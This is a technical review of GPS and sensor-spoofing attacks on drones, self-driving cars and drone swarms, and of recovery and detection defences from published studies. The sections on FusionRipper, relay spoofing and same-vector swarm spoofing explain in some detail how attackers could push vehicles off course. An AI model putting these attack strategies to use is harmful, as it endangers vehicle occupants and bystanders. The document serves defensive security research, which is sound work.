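PID-Piper keeps the vehicle's ordinary PID controller and runs a neural network beside it. Dash and colleagues trained the network on 24 attack-free missions per vehicle to reproduce the PID controller's commands. They also tried a network that predicted the vehicle's state and had the PID controller compute the command from it, but the controller overreacted to the remaining prediction error. In a test flight under attack, the roll angle was off by an average of 3.9 degrees with that arrangement and 0.9 degrees with the network that issued commands directly.

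Two design choices make the network less sensitive to false readings. Dash and colleagues cut its inputs from 44 to 24, dropping those that change most under attack, such as raw GPS and inertial readings. The network also stores information from recent inputs and gives little weight to any new input that suddenly differs from them.

A cumulative sum like SAVIOR's triggers the takeover, but it adds up the differences between the network's commands and the PID controller's instead of sensor residuals. When the sum exceeds a threshold, between 18 and 24 degrees depending on the vehicle, the network's commands go to the motors. Control returns to the PID controller once the two sets of commands agree again.

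The network has no protected sensor and reads position and angle from the same estimator as the PID controller, so it can help only while most of its inputs are correct and the false ones differ clearly from recent inputs. Dash and colleagues therefore exclude attacks on all sensors at once and drastic manipulations that never stop.

The tests used six vehicles, including two real drones and a real rover. As in the group's later studies, software simulated the attacks by adding errors to the sensor readings, without real sound or radio signals. Out of 30 simulated missions with large errors in the GPS or gyroscope readings, 25 ended within ten metres of the destination and none crashed. The other five missed by 14.5 metres on average, mostly because the attack came too late in the mission for the network to correct the course. Without recovery, all the missions crashed. The real vehicles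 succeeded in about 87 percent of missions, but these covered only 50 metres, so a ten-metre margin is generous.

Recovery added no time to the missions, and Dash and colleagues estimate that the extra computing raised power consumption by 0.84 percent. They report no false positives, but they count a needless takeover as a false positive only if it ruins the mission. The network took over in 3 of 30 attack-free missions and completed all three.

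For the stealthy test, Dash and colleagues gave the attacker the alarm threshold and injected the largest error that would stay below it, so the neural network never took over. Over five kilometres of simulated straight flight, the drone strayed less than 10 metres with PID-Piper, about 70 metres with SAVIOR and more than 160 metres with control invariants. This is a fair test of the alarm, but not of the network. The researchers acknowledge that someone who knew the model or its training data could craft inputs to mislead it, and they suggest countermeasures, but they did not try the attack.

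### How quickly a calculated position goes wrong

PID-Piper fails when the attacker reaches several sensors. Pattabiraman (2022), presenting the group's work, gave the example of a simultaneous attack on GPS and gyroscope. With two false inputs, the network has much less reliable information to fall back on. An alternative that works for a short time only is dead reckoning, which means ignoring the sensors and calculating the drone's position from where it was before the attack and how it must have moved since.

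Suppose the software misjudges the drone's tilt by 0.3 degrees. It then gets the sideways pull of the rotors wrong by about 0.05 metres per second squared. A constant error *a* in acceleration becomes an error of *at* in speed and ½*at*² in position:

- after 5 seconds, the position is wrong by 0.6 metres;
- after 20 seconds, by 10 metres;
- after a minute, by 90 metres.

Air resistance would slow this growth somewhat, but nothing would correct the estimate until a trustworthy position reading arrived. A better model of the drone slows the drift by making *a* smaller, but halving *a* extends the time before the drone is ten metres off by only about 40 percent, from 20 seconds to 28.

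### Working out which sensors to distrust

Some recovery methods stop using the drone's sensors as soon as an attack is detected and rely on calculation alone. In *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks*, Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues (2024) tested one such method on a real drone while falsifying its GPS and accelerometer readings. The recovery software disconnected all five types of sensor, including three that were working. During take-off, it did not detect that the drone had reached its target height of 10 metres and sent it up to 18 metres. The drone later landed 15 metres from its destination.

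Their own system, DeLorean, which they first posted in 2022, disconnects only the sensors that seem compromised. It works in four steps:

1. While no alarm sounds, the software records the drone's state in successive windows of 15 to 18.5 seconds, depending on the vehicle.
2. When PID-Piper's detector raises an alarm, the software discards the current window, which the attack may have corrupted, and keeps the one before it.
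3. A diagnosis routine checks how abruptly each part of the state has been changing, and marks the corresponding sensors as compromised or sound.
4. The software calculates the compromised parts of the state from the trusted record and takes the rest from the working sensors. A recovery controller then steers by the combined state.

In the last step, the software uses dead reckoning, which means it runs its motion model forward from the last trusted state to the present. If only the GPS is compromised, the gyroscope and barometer still provide the drone's rotation and height, so the software relies much less on the model.

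For the diagnosis, Dash and colleagues measured how much each quantity changes from one step to the next in attack-free flights, and set a limit δ at the median change plus three standard deviations. They express the test as a factor graph, which breaks a large probability calculation into small pieces. With the functions they chose, a sensor is suspect if the change in its part of the state exceeds δ in two successive comparisons, so a single jolt doesn't count. In simulation, the diagnosis identified the right sensors in 95 percent of cases on average, and in attack-free flights it rejected three out of four of the detector's false alarms. The rule looks less suited to a slow drift, which changes the state very little from one step to the next.

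Dash and colleagues flew 100 missions per method on each simulated vehicle, with attacks on one to five types of sensor:

| Types of sensor attacked | Success with PID-Piper | Success when all sensors are dropped (added mission time) | Success with DeLorean (added mission time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 90% (14.5%) | 100% (2.4%) |
| 2 | 20% | 84% (14.7%) | 100% (3.7%) |
| 3 | 0% | 84% (14.5%) | 100% (7.8%) |
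| 4 | 0% | 82% (12.4%) | 88% (10.3%) |
| 5 | 0% | 82% (12.6%) | 82% (12.6%) |

With three or more types of sensor under attack, every PID-Piper mission ended in a crash. The last two columns match in the bottom row because a diagnosis can't help when every sensor is under attack. Results on four real vehicles were similar. Every mission succeeded when up to three types of sensor were attacked, 80 percent succeeded when all five were, and no vehicle crashed. Recovery used 14 to 22 percent more battery, mainly because the motors worked harder and ran for longer. A delivery drone near the limit of its range might not have enough charge left for that.

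In a repeat of the take-off and landing test, the real drone stayed within 1.5 metres of its planned path during the first attack and landed at its destination. The two attacks lasted 25 and 20 seconds. The experiments also assumed that an attacker's equipment has a range of 200 metres, so a drone that keeps moving soon flies out of range. That assumption is reasonable for a transmitter on a rooftop, but an attacker who followed the drone could keep up the attack for minutes, and the calculated part of the state would keep drifting throughout.

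The method depends most on its trusted record. Dash and colleagues assume every mission starts in a place free of attacks, and they chose a window long enough to outlast the slowest attack they could find, a small constant GPS error that escaped the detector for 15 to 18 seconds. An attacker who knows this can vary the error to stay hidden for longer and corrupt the record. They tried three such attacks on a simulated drone. The detector caught a randomly varying error within one window. A slowly growing error and an intermittent one pushed the drone 3.3 and 2.1 metres off its path and then got into the record, but the corruption was so small that the drone still recovered. Three trials can't establish how much corruption a more patient attacker could build up.

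### Recovering without breaking the rules of the flight

DeLorean's experiments assumed that nothing was in the drone's way. *SpecGuard* (Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman, 2024) dropped that assumption and found that recovery methods often save a drone from the attack but then fly it into an obstacle. A drone's autopilot normally enforces rules such as a minimum height, a minimum distance from obstacles and a geofence (a virtual boundary around the permitted airspace), but earlier recovery software ignored them. In one simulation, an existing method recovered a drone from a gyroscope attack but flew it at 15 metres, although the mission required at least 25.

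SpecGuard replaces the recovery controller with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions and adjusts itself to earn a higher score. Dash and colleagues took 12 rules from the settings of common autopilots and wrote them in signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions that must hold over time:

- *G*(distance to obstacle > 5 m) means that the distance must always exceed five metres.
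- *F*[*t*₁, *t*₂](distance to waypoint < 5 m) means that the drone must come within five metres of the waypoint at some moment between *t*₁ and *t*₂.

Each rule then becomes part of the training score. A score of 1 for obeying and 0 for breaking a rule would tell the network nothing about how close it had come to trouble, so the score changes gradually. For the obstacle rule, with *d* the distance and τ the required minimum, the score is 1 when *d* is greater than τ, and otherwise

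ρ = 2 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*d* − τ))) − 1

With τ at five metres and the constant *k* set to 1 for illustration, a drone four metres from a wall scores −0.46 and one two metres away scores −0.91. The network learns that the closer position is worse, so it can turn the drone away earlier. In attack-free missions, networks trained with all-or-nothing scores committed about a quarter of the possible violations, while those trained with graded scores committed none.

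Training continued against a second network that chose which sensor to falsify, by how much and for how long, and whose reward rose by as much as SpecGuard's fell. GPS errors alone can reach 50 metres in any direction, which is too wide a range to train on thoroughly. Dash and colleagues narrowed it by first passing the attacked readings through DeLorean's reconstruction, so that SpecGuard had to handle only the error that remained. The rate of violations under attack rose from 13.5 percent to 67.9 percent without the reconstruction, and to 60.4 percent when the reconstruction was used with the ordinary controller instead of SpecGuard's.

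In flight, the trained network takes over when PID-Piper's detector signals an attack, and DeLorean's diagnosis identifies the bad sensor. The network steers until the detector indicates the attack is over. Dash and colleagues also tried a version that flew the drone all the time, but it took four times as long to train and recovered more slowly.

SpecGuard therefore relies on the assumptions of both earlier systems and on one more. The drone has to measure its distance from a wall to avoid it, and the study excludes sophisticated attacks on LiDAR and radar. It also assumes that the attacker reaches only one type of sensor at a time. When Dash and colleagues attacked GPS and gyroscope together in 600 simulated missions, SpecGuard failed to prevent violations in 24 percent of cases.

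The simulated tests covered more than 18,000 missions in ten settings, including high-rise streets, parks and a factory. Under large attacks, SpecGuard reached its destination in 92 percent of missions, with no collisions. DeLorean did so in about 46 percent, and 81 percent of its failures were collisions. That 46 percent is far below the figures in the table above, but the new settings were full of obstacles, and a mission had to end within 5 metres of its destination instead of 10.

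Mission time usually increased by 3 to 7 percent. Attacks on the barometer caused no delay or violations, because GPS and a downward-looking motion sensor could supply the height instead. This kind of reconstruction can continue for as long as the attack does, because another sensor keeps correcting the estimate.

Only 40 missions used real vehicles. A drone succeeded in 18 of 20 and a rover in all 20. Missions took 6 to 7 percent longer, and the processor did 14 to 15 percent more work. Dash and colleagues did not measure the extra energy use. Some of the simulated failures were fairly benign. In one, the GPS attack continued as the drone approached a target between two obstacles, and the drone kept its distance from the obstacles and landed seven metres short of the target.

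Under stealthy attacks, SpecGuard completed 90 percent of missions and broke rules in about 15 percent of cases. The study assumes an attacker who knows the vehicle's hardware and software, but its evaluation reused attack methods from earlier papers, with errors that stayed constant or gradually grew or shrank. Training a network against an opponent is good preparation, but it doesn't replace testing the finished network with an attack designed against it. A later drone controller, *ARMOR* (2025), addresses what it describes as limitations of adversarial training under physical attacks. It steers by a learned internal summary of the drone's state, designed to withstand attacks, instead of using the sensor-derived state directly.

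### Treating an alarm as uncertain evidence

DeLorean and SpecGuard need a yes-or-no answer on whether each sensor is under attack, and a wrong answer either disconnects a good sensor or keeps a bad one. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (Andersson and Dán, April 2026) proposes LASE-AD, which instead keeps a running probability of attack for each sensor.

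They tested it on a simulated cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a cart moves back and forth to balance a pole. A wheel encoder measures the cart's position and speed, a camera measures its position and the pole's angle, and an IMU measures acceleration and the pole's rate of turn. An alarm about position could come from the encoder or the camera. If an alarm about speed follows and the angle looks normal, the encoder is the more likely source.

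Bayes' rule turns this reasoning into numbers. Suppose the software gives the encoder a 10 percent chance of being under attack, and the detector sounds in 70 percent of checks during an attack and 5 percent otherwise. After one alarm the probability is

0.1 × 0.7 / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.61

A second alarm would raise the probability to 0.96 if the two alarms were independent. Real alarms tend to come in runs, so LASE-AD accounts for the previous alarm and raises the probability by less. Once it classifies a sensor as untrustworthy, it disconnects the sensor and recalculates its recent estimates without that sensor's data to remove the effect of false readings.

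When the probability is in between, the software can probe by giving the cart a push. It estimates the cart's state with and without the suspect sensor, then looks for the push that would make the two estimates' predictions differ most. The gap between the predictions is roughly *F* + *Gu*, where *u* is the push, *F* is the gap without a push, and *G* is the difference in a unit push's effect between the two estimated states. The push must be safe whichever estimate is right. The next readings will fit one estimate better than the other. Unlike the probing that Tian and colleagues proposed, this doesn't depend on keeping the movement secret.

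Andersson and Dán ran each attack in 50 ten-second simulations. They compared LASE-AD with filters that give less weight to odd readings, and with a method that ignored all the sensors after an alarm and relied on prediction. Some of these alternatives kept the pole up during a half-second attack, but all of them dropped it every time when the attack lasted a few seconds, even though the prediction-only method had the unrealistic advantage of being told when the attack ended. This is the same problem as with dead reckoning, on a machine that leaves very little time to correct an error. LASE-AD failed far less often, and probing helped most when attacks on two sensors overlapped and the alarms alone couldn't separate them.

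The attacks added fixed errors and were not designed to exploit the method, and the tests did not use a drone or any other real vehicle. Probing may also be less useful for drones. It works on the cart-pole because the effect of a push depends on the pole's angle. A drone's rotors produce the same acceleration wherever the drone is. If two estimates differed only in position, as could happen with a false GPS position, *G* would be zero and no manoeuvre could tell them apart.

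## GPS spoofing of a self-driving car's position

Unlike most drones, a self-driving car carries a LiDAR and a detailed map, which it can use to check its GNSS position. Software matches each laser scan to the map to estimate the car's position without satellite signals. Many researchers expected this second estimate to protect such cars from GPS spoofing.

Interference with satellite navigation is now common enough that that protection matters. The European Space Agency, in *No signal left behind* (2026), cites reports that malicious interference affected more than 10,000 ships worldwide in the second quarter of 2025, eight times as many as in the first. Monitoring stations in Amsterdam and Trondheim also helped researchers trace powerful interference over Europe, Greenland and Canada to a Russian military satellite system. The ship figure doesn't separate jamming from spoofing or cover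 cars.

### How the car weighs its position sources

In Apollo, the Baidu driving software, the IMU delivers data 200 times a second, the LiDAR matching produces a position five times a second, and GNSS produces one every second. A Kalman filter combines them. It moves its last estimate forward using the IMU, whose errors build up, and then corrects the result whenever a LiDAR or GNSS position arrives. For the car's sideways position on the road, the correction is

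*x̂* = *x* + *K*(*z* − *x*), where *K* = *P* / (*P* + *R*)

*x* is the predicted position, *z* is the sensor's reading and *x̂* is the new estimate. *P* and *R* are the variances (the squares of the typical errors) of the prediction and the reading. The gain *K* is close to 0 when *P* is much smaller than *R*, which keeps the estimate near the prediction, and close to 1 when *P* is much larger, which moves the estimate almost all the way to the reading. After the correction, *P* shrinks to (1 − *K*)*P*. The earlier drone example used a fixed gain of 0.1, but a Kalman filter recalculates the gain for every reading.

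An outlier test keeps extreme readings out of the filter. A common version rejects a reading if (*z* − *x*)² / (*P* + *R*) exceeds 3.84, which happens by chance for about 5 percent of genuine readings.

In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) tested how well sensor fusion protects against GPS spoofing. They chose Apollo's localisation software, which Baidu had measured as accurate to 5.4 centimetres, and searched exhaustively for the false GNSS positions that would shift its position estimate the most within ten seconds. On a synthetic drive without sensor noise, even the worst attack moved the estimate by only 7.6 centimetres, because the software's outlier test kept each false step small and five LiDAR corrections came between steps.

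In 76 percent of the ten-second windows from a real drive recorded in Sunnyvale, California, no attack could shift the filter's estimate by 0.895 metres, which is enough to take a car off a narrow local road. But in 14 percent, the error grew exponentially and passed two metres.

### How the false position takes over

The table applies the two formulas to a filter whose own estimate is either fairly certain or uncertain. The numbers are illustrative, and the GNSS reading has a typical error of 15 centimetres in both columns.

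| | Certain estimate | Uncertain estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error of the prediction | 5 cm | 30 cm |
| Gain *K* for the GNSS reading | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Largest false offset that passes the outlier test | 31 cm | 66 cm |
| Resulting shift of the estimate | 3 cm | 53 cm |

When the filter is uncertain of the car's position, it accepts a false GPS position twice as far from its estimate and gives it eight times the weight, so the estimate moves 17 times as far.

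With the certain estimate, later LiDAR readings correct most of the error. If the LiDAR position has a typical error of 5 centimetres, five readings remove more than 80 percent of the 3-centimetre shift. With the uncertain estimate, the false GPS correction has cut the filter's calculated typical error from 30 centimetres to 13, even though the estimated position is now wrong. If the LiDAR is also degraded, with a typical error of 20 centimetres, the outlier test rejects any LiDAR reading more than 47 centimetres from the estimate. The true position is 53 centimetres away, so the filter rejects the correct LiDAR reading and keeps following the false GPS position.

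Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect. In the Sunnyvale recording, it was most strongly associated with uncertainty in the filter's estimate at the start of the attack and in the LiDAR matching during it. Both uncertainties come from ordinary sensor noise and imperfect matching, which is why the effect never appeared in the noise-free drive.

An attacker can't see or control these uncertain periods, so in FusionRipper, the attack that Shen and colleagues designed, the attacker waits for one. The attacker follows the car, keeps the false GNSS position slightly to one side, and watches how the car moves. While the LiDAR corrections outweigh the false position, the car stays near the middle of its lane. If it drifts noticeably, the filter is probably in an uncertain period, and the attacker rapidly increases the offset. The car drifts in the opposite direction to the false position.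 If the estimate moves to the right, for example, the controller steers left to bring the estimate back to the lane centre. Apollo's obstacle detection doesn't prevent this, because the software relies on localisation alone to keep the car on the road.

Shen and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it moved the fused position sideways by the distance needed to leave the road (0.895 metres on local roads and 1.945 metres on highways) or enter the oncoming lane (2.405 and 2.855 metres). They started an attack at every GNSS reading in six recorded drives, one from Apollo and five from a dataset collected by the South Korean university KAIST. Within two minutes, at least 97 percent of the attacks in every drive reached the off-road distance and at least 91.3 percent reached the oncoming-lane distance, taking about half a minute on average. On the Apollo drive, random false positions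 reached these distances in only 3.7 and 0.2 percent of attempts.

These rates use the best attack settings for each drive, which the researchers found by trying many combinations on that same drive. With settings chosen from other drives, the average success rates were 84.2 and 80.7 percent. The test otherwise favoured the defender. The KAIST data had no LiDAR map, so Shen and colleagues gave the filter perfect LiDAR positions, and they picked the local drives on which the filter's uncertainty was lowest.

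The researchers did not transmit radio signals or attack a real car. In a simulator running the complete Apollo software, the car hit a road barrier in one scenario and a stop sign in another. On the road, the attacker would also have to track the moving car to within centimetres. When the researchers tripled the expected errors in the false signal, the off-road success rate on the Apollo drive fell to 84 percent. Apollo was the only production-grade system they could obtain, so the results don't show whether cars from other companies are vulnerable.

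### Comparing the position with the lane markings

Shen and colleagues suggested lane detection as one remedy that needed no new hardware. Many ordinary cars already use a camera to find the lane markings and stay between them. Driverless cars had made little use of this for localisation, because it gives only the car's position within the lane, not on the map. But the camera should be able to detect when the car is leaving its lane.

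*Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2023) turned the suggestion into a defence called LD3. It looks up the fused position on the map to find how far the car should be from the lane centre, and compares this with the distance the camera measures. LD3 keeps a cumulative sum of the differences, as SAVIOR does for drones, subtracting an allowance of 0.6 metres from each one and raising an alarm when the sum exceeds 0.1 metres. A difference of up to 0.6 metres therefore never raises an alarm, one above 0.7 metres does so at once, and one in between does so if it persists.

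The car's steering makes the attack easier to detect. When the fused position drifts 35 centimetres to the right, the controller moves the car about 35 centimetres to the left. The camera registers the real movement, so the two measurements end up 70 centimetres apart.

LD3 checks the fused position rather than the raw GNSS reading because ordinary GNSS errors would cause too many false alarms. Checking the fused position also limits the attacker's choice of location. LD3 has to switch off where there are no lane markings, such as at junctions, but a FusionRipper attacker cannot choose where the filter will become uncertain. Of 1,813 attacks that Shen and colleagues examined, only 15 reached their goal on a stretch without markings.

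#### Stopping in the lane

After an alarm, the car's exact position is uncertain, so pulling over would be risky. LD3 instead brakes at 4 metres per second squared and stops in the current lane. Stopping from 27 metres per second, a typical highway speed in the tests, takes about seven seconds and 93 metres, during which the car still has to steer.

The software doesn't simply switch to the camera, since an attacker might have caused the alarm by misleading the lane detection. It adds up how far each source has recently placed the car from the lane centre, giving two totals, *s*_fused and *s*_lane. Each source then gets an uncertainty factor, which for the fused position is

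*f*_fused = *s*_fused / √(*s*_fused × *s*_lane)

If the fused position's total is four times the camera's, its factor is 2 and the camera's is 0.5. LD3 combines these factors with each source's reported uncertainty and uses the result as *R* in a small Kalman filter, so the source that reports the larger deviation gets less weight. An attacker can avoid the penalty by keeping the reported deviations small, but smaller deviations also steer the car less.

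#### Tests on recordings, in simulation and on a vehicle

Shen and colleagues tested LD3 on 562 FusionRipper attacks in four KAIST drives, including one with snow on the road. Without the defence, more than 98 percent of the attacks achieved their goal of shifting the car sideways by 1.3 metres on local roads or 1.9 metres on highways. LD3 raised no false alarms and detected all the attacks before the car touched a lane line. In four highway attacks, the car briefly crossed the line while braking, but it always stopped inside its lane.

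How the car steered while braking mattered as much as detecting the attack. In a comparison where the car braked but kept steering by the fused position, more than 75 percent of the attacks on one highway drive still reached their goal, although LD3 had detected every one.

The perfect detection record comes from 562 attacks that started at successive moments in only four drives, and the researchers chose the alarm settings using those same drives. They also had to calculate what the lane detector would have reported under attack, because the cameras had recorded the images during normal driving. A separate 25-kilometre night drive, with 98 attacked and 98 normal segments, again gave no missed attacks and no false alarms.

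SAVIOR did only slightly better than random guessing on the KAIST drives. On a winding route, its simple car model accumulated an average error of more than a metre within one second, but a shift of less than half a metre can take a car out of a narrow lane. SAVIOR's drone tests had involved much larger deviations.

The researchers installed LD3 in Apollo and simulated four scenarios ten times each, adding the false shift to the car's position in software. The car detected the attack and stopped in its lane every time. Without LD3, it left the road or hit a tree, a barrier or a lane divider.

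The physical test used a driverless chassis the size of an ordinary car, in a marked lane in a car park. With the defence, the vehicle strayed by at most about 0.4 metres and stopped close to the centre of the lane in all six attacked runs, at speeds of 2 and 4 metres per second. Without it, the vehicle drifted more than two metres and the operators had to stop it by remote control. The test is evidence that the defence's braking and steering work, but it didn't show that a camera can measure the lane on a real vehicle under attack, because the lane position came from the map and the unmodified localisation data instead.

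#### Attackers who know about LD3

For the stealthy attack, Shen and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows everything about the detector and can control the fused position instantly and exactly, which is far more than FusionRipper allows. They calculated that such an attacker could shift the car by 0.7 metres without triggering an alarm. If the attacker also knew where the lane detector would make an unusually large error, the shift could reach 1.06 to 1.29 metres, depending on the drive.

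All these values are below the 1.3 metres the study set as the goal on local roads, but the margin depends on lane width. The 2020 study assumed narrower lanes, where 0.895 metres was enough to take a car off a local road. In such a lane, a well-timed stealthy attack could succeed.

However, the 0.7-metre figure is probably too high for an attack that lasts, because it leaves out the effect of the steering. Once the car has actually moved 0.7 metres, an accurate camera measurement would put the disagreement at about 1.4 metres and set off the alarm. To stay hidden, the attacker would have to keep the actual shift to around 0.3 metres, not counting errors in lane detection.

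The other adaptive attack targeted the camera. A pattern on the road surface can make a lane detector report lines that bend away from the real ones. This doesn't affect the steering before an alarm, because until then LD3 uses the camera only for comparison. Shen and colleagues assumed that the pattern had already triggered an alarm and applied its effect while the car was braking. They averaged the errors from 40 earlier such attacks. The car strayed by 8 centimetres on average and stopped 2 centimetres from the centre, because the camera showed the larger deviation and LD3 therefore gave its readings much less weight. These attacks were not designed to defeat LD3's weighting, so one that was might be more effective.

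Shen and colleagues did not test an attacker who misleads GNSS and the camera together. They consider this impractical for now because the attacker would have to lay the pattern meant to fool the camera in advance, without knowing where the filter would become uncertain.

An attacker who only wants to stop the car has a much easier task, because triggering a false alarm is enough. Shen and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that even a perfect detector could leave a car stopped in the middle of a highway. The LD3 study counters that drivers behind should be able to stop if they keep a safe distance, and that leaving the lane would be more dangerous. Stopping in the lane is a reasonable choice between two bad outcomes, but it still lets an attacker block a road.

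### Using bumps in the road

LD3 acts after the false position has begun to move the car. A detector in the GNSS receiver could warn of the attack earlier. *Resilience and Validation of GNSS PNT Solutions* (Humphreys, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a research report funded by the US Department of Transportation, describes one that relies on the small, irregular movements of a car on a road.

A satellite signal travels on a carrier wave, whose cycles are about 19 centimetres long on the main GPS frequency. A good receiver can measure its position within one cycle to a few millimetres, but not the number of whole cycles between it and the satellite. When a wheel hits a bump, the antenna rises perhaps a few centimetres. The IMU registers the jolt, and the phase of each genuine signal shifts by a matching amount. A spoofer some distance away can't predict these movements, so its signals have the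 wrong phase.

The software combines the IMU data with earlier measurements to predict the phases, and finds the whole numbers of cycles that fit best. The remaining misfit, ε, is small if everything agrees. The detector adds up the last ten values, which cover two seconds:

Ψₖ = εₖ₋₉ + εₖ₋₈ + … + εₖ

The detector raises an alarm if Ψ exceeds a threshold. Humphreys and colleagues set the threshold to the highest value of Ψ they found in attack-free driving in Austin, Texas, with separate thresholds for moderately built-up streets and for streets between tall buildings. Reflections from buildings also disturb the phase, so the threshold for streets between tall buildings had to be much higher. These recordings produced no false alarms because the thresholds were set from them, but driving in another city might produce some.

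Testing the detector fairly was difficult because the researchers were not allowed to transmit false signals in a city, and laboratory spoofing usually leaves traces of the genuine signal that make detection too easy. They therefore replaced each recorded measurement with a genuine one from a fraction of a second earlier or later, correcting for the satellites' movement. The measurements from all the satellites were still consistent with each other, but the bumps came at the wrong time. To do the same by radio, an attacker might need a drone between the receiver and each satellite, exactly cancelling that satellite's genuine signal.

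In the published example, the attack began as a car pulled away from a traffic light on a moderately built-up street. The subtlest version shifted the measurements by 0.05 seconds and produced a position error of half a metre after ten seconds. The software detected all three versions within one second with an industrial-grade IMU and within two seconds with a cheap consumer IMU. An earlier test that compared GNSS and inertial positions, without using carrier phase, took three minutes.

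The threshold for streets between tall buildings would have missed the subtlest attack with the better IMU and all but the strongest with the cheap one. This is because a poor IMU makes the Kalman filter's prediction less certain, so the filter gives the false GNSS data more weight and detects less inconsistency. Commercial passenger cars also lacked the required combination of precise GNSS and inertial data when the report appeared.

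The method depends on the attacker not knowing the car's exact movements. Humphreys and colleagues note that a smooth offset added to the genuine measurements would preserve every bump, so the detector would miss it. An attacker working from outside would have to measure the antenna's motion to within a centimetre and reproduce it almost instantly.

Later work looks for slow drifts without using carrier phase. Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026), in *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving*, compare the distance travelled according to GNSS with the distance from the car's motion sensors, and train a neural network to track how the gap changes over time. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) describes a harder case, in which the false track fits both the car's actual motion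 and the road network. Such a track could get past detectors that rely on small discrepancies in the fused data.

### Authenticating the satellite signal

A car can use cryptography to reject some false signals before it calculates its position. Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, broadcasts authentication data that any suitable receiver can check. The service, Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), became operational on 24 July 2025 after a public test phase that began in November 2021, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)*.

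Each satellite sends a navigation message that includes its orbit and clock data. With OSNMA, Galileo also sends short codes computed from this data with a secret key, and releases the key shortly afterwards. By the time a key is released, Galileo has moved on to the next one, so the old key can't be used to forge new messages. The receiver uses the released key to check the codes, and confirms that the key belongs to a chain that Galileo has digitally signed. The receiver doesn't have to store any secret that an attacker could extract by taking it apart.

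A successful check proves that the data came from Galileo unaltered, but not that the signal came straight from the satellite. An attacker can shift the calculated position by delaying a signal without changing its message. The signal travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a delay of ten nanoseconds makes a satellite appear three metres further away.

In the simplest case, an attacker picks up all the signals with one antenna and immediately rebroadcasts them. The extra delay is the same for every satellite, so the victim's receiver attributes it to an error in its own clock and calculates the position of the attacker's antenna. Delaying the satellites' signals by different amounts can produce other positions. *Consumer INS Coupled with Carrier Phase Measurements for GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2025) identifies such replay and relay as the main gap left by message authentication. The EU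 Agency for the Space Programme (EUSPA), in *Galileo to be the first GNSS to offer authentication service worldwide*, acknowledges that OSNMA makes spoofing significantly harder but does not prevent spoofing or jamming.

Jamming can also interfere with authentication, because a receiver has to read the message before it can check it. RNTF's *Galileo ONSMA impacted by jamming* (2026) describes a Finnish study in which strong jamming degraded the service. The car's software must then either do without GNSS or accept unauthenticated signals, which would again expose it to spoofing. The protection also currently covers only Galileo. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* lists authentication for GPS navigation data among the planned extensions.

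Galileo's next step is to authenticate the part of the signal that receivers use to measure distance. Its Signal Authentication Service, still in preparation, encrypts this part so that a spoofer can't generate it in advance. On 16 September 2026, five satellites broadcast the encrypted signal over Europe for two hours, and receivers in Norway and the Netherlands used it to find their positions. EUSPA's *Galileo achieves first-ever civil authenticated GNSS position using Signal Authentication Service (SAS)* (2026) describes this as the first civil position for which both the navigation data and the distance measurements were authenticated.

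Encryption makes GPS signals much harder to forge, but an attacker can rebroadcast a signal without decrypting it. The road-bump detector may help against these relays. A relayed signal reflects the movements of the attacker's antenna, and when the victim's car hits a bump, its distance to the attacker's transmitter changes by the same amount for every relayed satellite signal. The receiver would treat this change as a clock error, while the IMU would measure a jolt that should have affected each satellite's signal differently. Humphreys and colleagues did not test a relay, and reflections between tall buildings could still hide the mismatch.

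## GPS spoofing of a whole drone swarm

Drones in a swarm can check their GNSS positions against the measured distances between them, which a lone drone or car can't do. Ultra-wideband radios measure these distances without satellites by timing very short pulses between two drones. Mykytyn, Brzozowski and colleagues (2023) proposed a simple version of this check in *GPS-Spoofing Attack Detection Mechanism for UAV Swarms*. For each pair of drones, software calculates the distance between their GNSS positions and raises an alarm if it differs from the radio measurement by more than a threshold.

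Comparing the drones' GPS positions with the distances their radios measure works well against an attacker with one transmitter. Drones that lock onto the same false signals compute nearly the same position, even in a formation 90 metres wide, while their radios still measure tens of metres between neighbours.

*SwarmRaft* (Dev, Madhwal and colleagues, 2025) added voting and recovery. One drone acts as leader and collects all the positions and distances. For each drone, the leader counts a neighbour as a vote in favour if the distance between the two matches their reported positions, and as a vote against if it doesn't. If most votes are against, the leader discards that drone's GNSS position and calculates a new one from its distances to drones that passed. In simulations where the attacker spoofed just under half the drones, the average error after recovery fell from about 19 metres to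 0.28 metres as the swarm grew.

### When every position moves by the same vector

Park and Yoo (August 2026), in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, set out a limit that applies to all such checks. Suppose the attacker adds the same vector *c* to every reported position *z*. For any two drones *i* and *j*,

(*z*ᵢ + *c*) − (*z*ⱼ + *c*) = *z*ᵢ − *z*ⱼ

so every distance between reported positions stays the same. The distances measured by radio don't change either, because the drones all steer off course together. The check therefore receives the same inputs as in a normal flight, and a better algorithm or a lower threshold can't help. Park and Yoo credit the principle to older work on locating networks, which established that distances fix a network's shape but not its place on the map.

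The table shows this for three drones, with coordinates in metres east and north. The radios measure 30, 40 and 50 metres in every case.

| | No attack | B's position shifted | All positions shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (100, 20) |
| Drone B | (30, 0) | (40, 0) | (130, 20) |
| Drone C | (0, 40) | (0, 40) | (100, 60) |
| Distance A–B | 30 | **40** | 30 |
| Distance A–C | 40 | 40 | 40 |
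| Distance B–C | 50 | **57** | 50 |

Voting can make things worse if the attacker spoofs most of the swarm. If three drones out of five report positions shifted by the same large vector, each of the three gets two votes in favour and two against, which is enough to pass under SwarmRaft's rule. The two unaffected drones get one in favour and three against, so the leader changes their accurate positions to match the false ones. Dev and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that fewer than half the drones are spoofed.

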